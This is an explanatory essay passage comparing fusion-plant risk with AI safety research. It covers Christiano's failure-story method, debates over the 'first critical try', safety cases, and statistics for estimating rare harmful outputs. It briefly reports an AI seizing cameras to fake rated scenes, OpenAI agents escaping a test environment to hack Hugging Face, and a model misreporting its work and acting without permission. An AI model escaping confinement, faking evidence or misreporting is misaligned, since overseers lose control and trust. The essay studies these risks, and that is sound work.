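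In the table, the funder can pay for both machines in full. If she has to split one budget and the chances of reaching the gain fall to 30% for the tokamak and 20% for the stellarator, the pair has a 12% chance of producing a plant, and she should fund the tokamak alone. Splitting the money makes more sense early on, when a few million dollars of computing or a small experiment can rule a concept out. Once a machine costs billions, it is better to fund one fully and continue cheaper work on a concept that would fail for different reasons.

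### Failures that mostly cost money

A fusion plasma can't run away the way a nuclear chain reaction can. ITER's plasma will contain less than a gram of fuel at any moment, and a disturbance stops the reaction. A disruption mainly damages the owner's machine. The public risk comes from the tritium on the site and the radioactive material in the structure, and engineers must still exclude a large release of either.

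For the rest, they can decide how rare a disruption must be by working out what it costs. A 400-megawatt plant with fixed costs of $400 million a year, for example, would produce electricity at $114 per megawatt-hour if it ran without a break. If each unsoftened disruption closed the plant for a month, 3.7 of them a year would raise the price to about $165, and one every ten years would raise it to $115. Cutting the rate from 3.7 a year to one every ten years would therefore be worth a great deal to the owner, but cutting it further would be worth very little. *The impact of disruptions on the economics of a tokamak power plant* (Maris, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a much fuller model to find the highest disruption rate that different designs could tolerate economically.

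Because the losses are mostly financial, CFS can learn about disruptions by letting some happen in SPARC. If SPARC were badly damaged, the company would lose money and perhaps years, but other groups could carry on, knowing more about what to avoid. The first power plants can run at reduced power while their operators find out how long the walls last. An owner who accepts that risk can go into business long before anyone could show that the machine will never fail.

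## Must AI safety research exclude every failure?

Fusion companies can recover from most of their failures, but some AI safety researchers fear that a capable enough AI system could cause a failure that nobody could recover from. They worry particularly about misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Some look for a method that would prevent misalignment no matter what future systems are like. Others expect to make AI safe enough through many partial measures, much as engineers did with aircraft.

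### A method with no failure story

*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes the most demanding version of the first approach. Paul Christiano calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether most safety methods would prevent this depends on what neural networks learn and how they change as they grow, which nobody can be sure of for future systems. Christiano therefore wants a training method that would work however those facts turn out. He rejects a method if he can tell any plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system. He also rejects it if the resulting system would be much less useful than its rivals, since developers would then probably use something else.

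This is counterexample-guided search done by hand. One of his examples begins with an AI that can predict what its cameras would show if it carried out a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI learns to predict their ratings. It then looks for the plan with the highest predicted rating.

In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. In some of the plans it considers, the AI would take control of the cameras through steps no rater could recognise, then show a faked scene. The fake can look better than anything the AI could really bring about, so it gets the highest rating. One commenter imagined dim goblins who use an AI robot to assemble furniture and who forget about anything out of sight. The robot learns to switch off its cameras and drag in finished furniture from the office next door.

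Christiano's first revision gives the raters AI assistants, which point out consequences that the raters would have missed. He then found a story in which the assistants fail too. The AI might learn how the world works by searching through an enormous number of possible explanations of the videos, and the one it settles on might be too complicated for any assistant to examine piece by piece. The AI would then know what was happening on computers outside the cameras' view, but the raters would have no way to access that knowledge.

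He revised the method again, so that the AI could use only explanations that a person could understand with help. This time his failure story contradicted itself, because the AI in it simulated the world atom by atom, including the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. But a less extreme version avoided the contradiction, so he went back to revising the method.

Christiano thinks that requiring a method to exclude every failure could speed research up rather than slow it down. Thinking of one way a method could fail is usually quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. He can work with simple, extreme cases, because the method has to handle those too. He also doesn't have to predict what future AI will look like or how soon it will arrive.

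In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story, which he thought was high enough to justify the gamble. If he failed, he expected to have found some simple cases in which misalignment seems inevitable, which other researchers could then study. He also gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight is coming, so he wanted experiments to continue at the same time. One success would be enough for his programme, but a method counts as a success only if it passes a very strict test for excluding failures.

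### How would anyone know that it worked?

Many people have told Christiano that his task is impossible, because any training method will go wrong under some conditions. He replies that in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't. But problems in those fields are precise, and nobody has defined what makes a failure story plausible. Christiano accepts this and calls feasibility one of his biggest concerns.

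Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he decides that a failure story is good enough for him to resume his search. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He will therefore discard some methods that would have worked.

He doesn't expect a proof of safety. At best he hopes for convincing arguments, followed by some years in which people look for a failure story and can't find one. Such a period can be misleading, as mathematicians know. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

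The evidence from such a search also has a limit. Suppose that a method has a 50% chance of being sound, and that one unsound method in ten has a flaw that nobody involved would ever think of. However long they search without finding a flaw, the chance that the method is unsound never falls below

0.05 / (0.50 + 0.05) ≈ 9%.

To get below that, they would need people who think differently, or experiments that could reveal a flaw nobody had imagined. Christiano would want such experiments before anyone used the method where a failure would be catastrophic. For example, researchers would train a system in the worst way their safety argument allowed and check whether it still behaved safely.

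Wei Dai, known for his work in cryptography, asked why that field's history hadn't made Christiano more pessimistic. Cryptographers can prove that a system resists every attack their definitions cover, but attackers may use one the definitions left out. Christiano suspected that theorists could usually have described those attacks beforehand, and that the systems' builders had other priorities. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where careful analyses had failed subtly.

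Both men could cite Meltdown and Spectre, attacks that the proofs about the seL4 microkernel don't exclude, in support of their views. Researchers had known since the 1990s that timing can leak secrets, which fits Christiano's account. But chip makers sold vulnerable processors for years before anyone found these particular attacks, so knowing about the general type of failure wasn't enough to exclude it.

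Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the original post calling egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange way to fail. He considers it the default result of training a powerful system towards almost any goal. Another commenter replied that most possible bridge designs would collapse at once, but new bridges hardly ever do, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that would stand up, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI.

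### The first critical try

Yudkowsky also thinks that humanity will get only one attempt at superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because a failed attempt could kill everyone and leave nobody to correct the mistake. Researchers call this attempt the first critical try. In 2026 he argued this at length, using space probes as his main examples.

NASA built its Viking 1 lander so that engineers could fix software mistakes by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent a correction to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They needed the antenna to send a repair, so they could not undo the mistake and never regained contact.

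In 1993 NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser had probably leaked past a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and chemistry involved and had experience from earlier probes, but nobody had tested this one for 11 months in zero gravity.

Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers face a harder version of the same problem. They can experiment safely only on systems that are too weak to kill everyone, but they need conclusions about systems strong enough to do so. A system may also behave well while it is weak because it can tell that misbehaving wouldn't succeed. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching what they do with ten dollars.

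Other researchers had already replied to earlier versions of this argument. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often goes from saying that alignment has to work on the first critical try to saying that nobody can learn from earlier failures. Christiano expects people to learn a great deal through ordinary trial and error. Sam Marks, another safety researcher, pointed out that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith added that people can learn from any failure they survive, and might even catch an AI trying to seize power.

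Yudkowsky answers that he never denied any of this and that the question is whether people will learn enough. France learned a lot from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, to stop another invasion. In 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where the defences were thin, and France had no second attempt.

Both sides therefore accept that there may be a critical try, and that researchers will learn something from earlier failures. They disagree about how much of what researchers learn will still apply on that try. Suppose that a superintelligent system could fail in 20 ways, and that each has a 5% chance of happening unless researchers have already seen and fixed it. If 10 of them show up in weaker systems and are fixed, the chance of avoiding the other 10 is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If 18 show up, the chance is 90%, and if none does,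 it is 36%. As one commenter noted, Yudkowsky's examples show that such a problem can be very hard, but they can't be used to work out which of these figures is closest.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives each side some support. In July, the company's agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, tightened its network restrictions and monitored its models more widely. In September, another agent used a gap in the restrictions to send questions to a public chatbot, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Warnings did come while failures were survivable, as Christiano and Marks expected, but the repairs after the first failure didn't prevent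 the second.

Having only one attempt doesn't make success unlikely. Another commenter observed that both armies in a war usually get one attempt, and one of them often wins. To judge their chances, the commenter argued, people also need to know how difficult the task is and who is working against them.

Surviving the first critical try wouldn't end the danger either, because developers would go on to build more systems. If the chance of disaster fell slowly, as 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on, the chance of surviving N tries would be

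99 / (N + 99),

which is 50% after 99 tries and keeps falling towards zero. If it fell faster, as 1/10², 1/11², 1/12² and so on, the first try would be just as dangerous, but the chance of surviving every later one as well would be 90%. Developers who repeat a dangerous step must therefore keep making it safer, and quickly.

### What engineers know before they launch

Some machines work the first time they are used. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, used to have colleagues who built electronics for the Parker Solar Probe. They couldn't rehearse a flight through the Sun's outer atmosphere, but their part of the probe worked perfectly. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes describes how such teams get a machine right the first time and asks whether AI developers could do the same. The AGI (artificial general intelligence) he has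 in mind could found and run a large company by itself.

| What the engineers need | A sensor | An AI that runs a company |
|---|---|---|
| An exact statement of what it should do | Report one quantity at set intervals, within stated limits of noise and drift | Nobody can write one, because inventing the business is part of the job |
| A list of the conditions it will meet | Temperature, vibration, radiation | A world that AI systems may be changing rapidly |
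| A model that predicts how it will perform | Physics, worked up from the tolerances of each component | No comparable theory exists |
| Tests that produce measurements to compare with the model | Vacuum chambers, centrifuges, radiation sources | Safe tests are possible, but there are no precise predictions to compare them with |

The teams also check the finished product obsessively and work in organisations that investigate every near miss. Byrnes doubts that any AI company has the culture or the time for this.

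Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had said that researchers worried about extinction make a very stupid mistake when they reject the safety practices of other fields. Achiam wanted them to write hundreds of pages about how AI should behave in each application. Byrnes agrees that the practices matter and thinks the task is hopeless without them, but he says nobody yet knows how to apply them to AGI. A specification would probably have to describe what the AI wants, since nobody can list what it should do.

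One reply is that developers need only specify what the AI must never do, such as break the law. Byrnes thinks this leaves the difficult part unsolved, because an AI that follows only the letter of a prohibition will find loopholes. If the AI reliably followed the spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages of prohibitions.

Another reply is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can test each step. Byrnes compares this to a physicist who fears that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and starts with a bomb a tenth of the size. If that test goes well, he tries one twice as big. The small explosions are safe to test, but he learns little from them about whether the full-sized one is safe.

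### Guarantees for smaller parts

Some of Byrnes's readers suggested starting with guarantees that engineers could give. One proposed showing that a language model resists certain kinds of hack 99.99% of the time. This wouldn't make the whole system safe, just as good brakes don't prevent every road accident, but it could help a lot. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry test track and yet fail at high speed in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability, which is working consistently under test conditions, from robustness, which is continuing to work when conditions change, and he thinks language models have much more reliability than robustness.

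Another reader pointed out that developers will run data centres full of AI systems. If 99.9% of them are aligned, they could watch the rest, much as unreliable people can form a reliable institution. But copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so using many copies would probably protect against failure even less than using separately written versions of a program does.

Engineers can also apply their usual methods to the equipment around the AI. For example, they can properly test a switch that cuts the power to a data centre, because they understand it well enough. Somebody would still have to notice the danger in time to use the switch, and it wouldn't stop a copy of the AI already running elsewhere.

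The most promising suggestion is to choose tasks that need only a weaker guarantee. An AI that is superhuman at mathematics could work inside an isolated computer and send out only proofs, which a simple program could check. The developers would have to ensure the AI stayed confined, but wrong proofs would do no harm. This wouldn't work for an AI that runs a company, because nobody can check a business decision in the same way.

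### Many layers instead of one insight

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on alignment at OpenAI, doesn't expect any single method to solve AI safety. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he compares it to computer security, where defenders rely on several imperfect layers. Putting those layers in place takes time. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used method of verifying files, by 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. A brilliant idea that arrives late may therefore achieve little unless developers have already built the systems needed to apply it.

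Airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but the death rate per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. Barak warns that AI developers don't have 50 years. They also can't judge success by a single outcome, as an airline can by counting safe landings.

He disagrees with Byrnes about specifications. Countries govern themselves with hundreds of thousands of pages of rules, and he wants AI systems to follow detailed rules in the same way. Where the rules are unclear, the AI should do what an ordinary person would find reasonable. For dangerous uses, he thinks developers should be able to make compliance as reliable as necessary, perhaps by using more computing power. He admits nobody knows how to do this yet, so his plan also depends on research that may not succeed.

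Barak considers detecting misuse even more important than preventing it. When a model's only defence is to refuse dangerous requests, an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If the model refuses 99% of the time, someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Monitoring changes the attacker's task from searching for a rare success to excluding every failure. If a monitoring system catches just 1% of attempts, the attacker has only a 5% chance of making all 300 without being caught.

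Detection helps only if someone can act on it before serious harm. Barak believes that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, so he expects people to have a chance to respond. Yudkowsky thinks humanity might not survive even one undetected failure. The case for layers is much stronger if Barak is right.

### Is a small improvement worth anything?

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who call their approach pragmatic AI safety, use the logic of search to choose research projects. They argue that a researcher's impact is the product of skill, drive, time and other factors. Someone with twice the usual amount of three of these factors could have eight times the usual impact, and someone with no time will achieve nothing. They conclude that most of the value will come from a few people and projects, so they look for work with a chance of an outsized effect.

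Hendrycks and Woodside don't think each project has to solve the whole problem. They disagree with researchers who reject a safety measure because an infinitely powerful opponent could defeat it, and point out that nobody has proved that RSA, an encryption method much of the internet relies on, is unbreakable either. People can reduce the probability of extinction a little at a time, even though extinction itself either happens or doesn't. By Hendrycks and Woodside's reasoning, going from 99.9% to 99.99% safe is very valuable.

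Whether it is enough to make failures rarer depends on whether someone is looking for them. Suppose an improvement cuts the share of inputs that make a model fail from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. For a user who enters 100 ordinary inputs, the chance of at least one failure drops from about 10% to 1%. An attacker who can try 100,000 inputs will almost certainly find a failure in either case, but she will need about ten times as many attempts. Hendrycks and Woodside would count that as progress because the attack takes more resources. The extra attempts also give a monitoring system more chances to catch her.

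Hendrycks and Woodside do insist that safety research exclude one kind of harm, making AI more capable without making it safer. Image classifiers tend to get better at spotting unfamiliar inputs as they become more accurate, so a researcher could report progress on safety when she has mostly built a better classifier. They want researchers to measure both safety and capability, and to prefer methods that improve safety by more than the gain in capability would predict.

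Gordon Worley, another alignment researcher, argues for much more caution. He expects the outcome of advanced AI to be either very good or very bad, with little in between. If so, overlooking an approach that would have worked is a smaller mistake than trusting one that fails, at least while there is time to look for another.

The argument is persuasive for a developer deciding whether to release a powerful system, but less so for a researcher choosing what to study. A wrong idea takes some of her time but does no further damage unless someone relies on it. Consistent with this, Christiano spends months on methods he expects to reject.

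Even for a developer, waiting isn't always the cautious choice. Suppose that a company's method has a 70% chance of leading to a good outcome, and that another year of research would raise this to 90%. If nothing else happens during the year, the company should wait. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will release a system with only a 20% chance of a good outcome first, waiting gives

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%,

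and going ahead looks better. Every company can reason this way about the others, so a race may lead them all to take a risk that each would prefer to avoid.

### What developers do in practice

AI companies have started to borrow the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases come from older industries in which failures can kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies working on the most capable models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In that proposal, "safe enough" means the risk is acceptable, so a safety case doesn't have to exclude every failure.

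Companies had already promised something similar for certain dangers. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment by Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from misaligned models and reduced them to acceptable levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave priority to severe harms that would be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI required safeguards before deploying a model that could make such harm more likely, and also during development if the model could open up entirely new routes to severe harm.

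The hack of Hugging Face happened before release, while OpenAI was testing its agents. Rules that apply only when a company deploys a model would have applied too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, mainly covered released models, but also some internal models that might get around human oversight.

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for an earlier stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a three-part plan in which developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, keep it inside a secure environment, and monitor it with a system that can automatically pause the training. They should also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, since good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence if it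 does.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is close to Byrnes's objection. The guidelines also don't cover use of the finished model, inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought a company that fully followed them would be far ahead of current practice.

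At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a nearly finished product for safety. But these faults were common enough to appear in tests, and a model with a much rarer fault might have passed.

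OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company relies on several layers of protection because the July attack showed that a secure environment could fail. During training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it depends mostly on confinement and monitoring. It trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

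Help Net Security reported in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered, and that stricter security had caused significant delays. A company that takes these precautions alone may fall behind, so OpenAI has also asked for rules that would bind its rivals. In one case it asked for something close to complete exclusion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI said that nobody should let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement until this can be done safely.

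InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a broader proposal from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They want developers to agree on a series of capability limits and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. For the first limit, they would ask mainly whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. They didn't say who would enforce the limits.

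Altman and Brockman would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from letting a model reason step by step. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. Unless that changes, other companies and governments would have to take OpenAI's word for when it had reached a limit.

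## How can rare failures of an AI model be estimated before they occur?

If 1.2 billion people each send a chatbot one request a week, and it fails badly once in a billion requests, it will fail badly about once a week. The developer would like to know this before release, but by the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion test requests without a failure. Published safety tests typically contain a few hundred or a few thousand requests. Developers therefore need to know how much they can infer from a small test with no failures, and whether they can learn more by a method other than counting failures.

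### What a clean result is worth

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model produce something harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much testers should change their beliefs about a model when red-teaming finds nothing harmful. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, but the calculation is simple enough for readers to check.

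Suppose a tester doesn't know whether a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts or to 0.05%. She tries 520 prompts, the number in a widely used set called AdvBench, and sees no harmful response. The worse model would pass this test with probability 0.999^520, or 59%, and the better one with probability 0.9995^520, or 77%. The ratio of the two is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77.

She should multiply the odds that she has the worse model by this likelihood ratio. If she began with even odds, the probability falls from 50% to about 44%, so she has learned very little.

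In general, let p be the worse model's harm rate and rp the better one's, so that r is one half in this example. To multiply the odds by a factor τ or less, the tester needs a clean result on

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

prompts. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, she needs 138 prompts to halve the odds. The table gives rounded figures for other cases, always with r at one half.

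| Worse model's harm rate | Prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140 | 460 | 910 |
| 0.1% | 1,400 | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 0.01% | 14,000 | 46,000 | 92,000 |
| 0.001% | 140,000 | 460,000 | 920,000 |

Which column to use depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, and the odds that the model is unsafe start even, the tester should wait to release it until those odds fall to 1 to 100.

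If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, a test that finds no harm can halve the odds that a model has a given harm rate, rather than half that rate, only if the given rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging their tests. Nobody has good estimates of which dangers are that rare. The choice of comparison matters much less than the harm rate, since comparing the model with a perfectly safe one, instead of one half as harmful, would only halve the number of prompts needed.

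A clean result is stronger evidence about common harms than critics of these tests tend to assume. If a tester has one of two models, with harmful response rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds that she has the worse one nearly 14-fold. Even a single harmful response should make her more confident that she has the better model, because the worse one would produce about five on average. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single harmful response instead raises the odds of the worse model by about half. It also proves that the model can produce the harm, which no number of clean responses can rule out.

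The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one template. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. A set of 520 prompts then provides about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur looked at nine public reports on AI companies' models and found that none included enough detail to make this correction.

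An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial, but that trial can be strong evidence. Suppose her campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. With a harm rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure would cut the odds by only a third. These percentages are invented. To get real ones, a company would have to try the same campaign on models it already knew to be unsafe or safe.

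### Estimating what sampling can't find

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on a problem it calls low-probability estimation. Given a model, a distribution of inputs and an exact definition of failure, the researcher tries to estimate how likely a random input is to cause the failure when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

The starting point for language models is Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They tested estimation methods on very small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, with one, two or four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the model choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. The inputs were strings of random tokens of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. To learn the true probabilities, they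 ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, and they kept tokens that came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs, so random sampling would usually never produce the chosen token.

One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose an output appears for one input in a million. The researcher changes the input distribution, favouring tokens that encourage this output, until it appears for one input in ten. If every input that produces it has become 100,000 times more common, she counts each one as only 1/100,000 of an event. When 50 of 500 inputs produce the output, her estimate is

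(50 / 500) × (1 / 100,000) = 1 in a million.

The sampling makes some inputs more common than others, so each input has its own weight. Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One adjusts the probability of each token separately. The other changes an input one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.

The other approach extrapolates from activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes to produce its output. Wu and Hilton's best method of this kind splits the activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. Suppose a network produces a certain output only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual for one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain six or seven unusual cases of each part, but almost certainly no input with both. Recombining the parts gives 4.3 billion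 artificial cases, about 43 of which have both, so the estimate is one in 100 million. This is correct if the two parts are independent, an assumption that failed for separately written versions of a program.

Both versions of importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation from activations, which did better than random sampling. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve, did only slightly better than guessing the same number every time.

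Wu and Hilton remained interested in activations because importance sampling has to find examples of the failure, which is sometimes practically impossible. A cryptographic hash function, for instance, scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one chosen string is practically impossible, but one can estimate that string's probability as 1 in 2^256 by treating the output as random. If a model's failure depended on the function producing that string, no search could realistically find an example.

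In a talk a year later, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) reported that methods that search for inputs still performed best. ARC had moved to even simpler networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to understand. Hilton also described the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that reasons from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well, though someone may first have to point out the relevant structure.

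*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that ARC researchers have since published a method that can beat sampling on wide random networks, including for some rare events. Nobody has yet confirmed the conjecture for trained models, which contain far more structure.

Parulekar and Liu also cast doubt on the 2024 ranking. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero.

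One proposed method applies an approach much like subset simulation to a model's activations. It ranks activations by how far the target token's score falls below the highest score among the other tokens. This gap shows how close the model came to failing, which engineers can't tell from a pass-or-fail result alone. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method gave the best results on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer.

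The new method can produce activations that no actual text would cause, and nobody has tried it on a model with more than four layers. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the typical error is nearly 50%. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as a diagnostic aid, not as proof that a model is safe.

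### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A chatbot normally generates its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request many times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always used the most likely next word. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

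Another AI model judged the answers, and even a small error rate matters with so many attempts. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if every answer was safe. Such errors probably don't explain most of the result, since the same judge flagged at least one answer from a different model, Olmo-3-7B, for only 18% of the requests.

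Running a model 10,000 times for each request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They compared the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then added the average difference to its activations as it wrote, which made it less likely to refuse. To keep this unsafe version close to the original, they could blend it with the original or switch back after the first few words. They then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it than the unsafe version. The estimates agreed well with those from plain sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

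Because these estimates take little compute, researchers could use them to study how much the wording of a request matters. They had another AI model write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request, none of them meant to trick the model being tested. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of just under one in a million of giving a harmful answer. One rewording raised this to 19%. A developer who has a very low estimate for one wording therefore still knows little about what will happen when many people ask the question in their own words.

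### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A developer who has a good estimate for every query in a test still has to predict what will happen over many more queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, make this prediction from a small sample in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour, and track how the highest probabilities grow as the sample gets larger.

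Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. They assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = A × n^(−b),

where A and b are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. The statistics of extreme values gives some reason to expect this pattern.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10^−6 chance of producing harm, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

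| Queries | Exponent | Chance of harm from the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

The developer would thus have warning of a serious problem before seeing a harmful response. But the forecast is sensitive to measurement errors. If the second measurement had been 1 in 20,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.6% instead of 1.7%.

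Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their sample sizes, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to the whole sample instead of only its riskiest queries, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

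To save computation, most of these tests measured the chance that a model would write one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would produce such an answer more than half the time. They also forecast how likely instructions from a business customer were to lead a model to choose power-seeking actions in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

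A service can be dangerous even if each query carries little risk, because the small risks add up. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of about a factor of 20 when starting from 1,000 queries.

Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed sentence with their own estimates of the chance of any harmful answer, and predicted the risk of unseen queries well. But their task was easier than that of Jones and colleagues, who extrapolated by up to a factor of a thousand. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the other 70%, so the second group was just over twice as large as the first, and many of its requests were rewordings of ones in the first. A chatbot that answers billions of requests would need extrapolation by a factor of a million or more, and nobody has checked whether the pattern continues that far.

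### When use differs from the test

All these estimates apply only to the kinds of input that the researchers chose. Jones and colleagues assumed that people would send the same kinds of query after release as in the test, and left changes in use for later work. Suppose a model fails only on one type of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 test prompts. Its failure rate in the test can't exceed 1 in 100,000, however badly it handles those requests, but it may fail every time for an attacker who sends nothing else.

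Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The result is weak evidence against the tests because their designers meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. A fairer comparison would need a large collection of real attacks, but Kaur knows of no public one.

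ARC hopes to deal with this problem by using a very broad distribution of inputs. If no input is more than K times as common in use as in the test distribution, then

failure rate in use ≤ K × failure rate in the test distribution.

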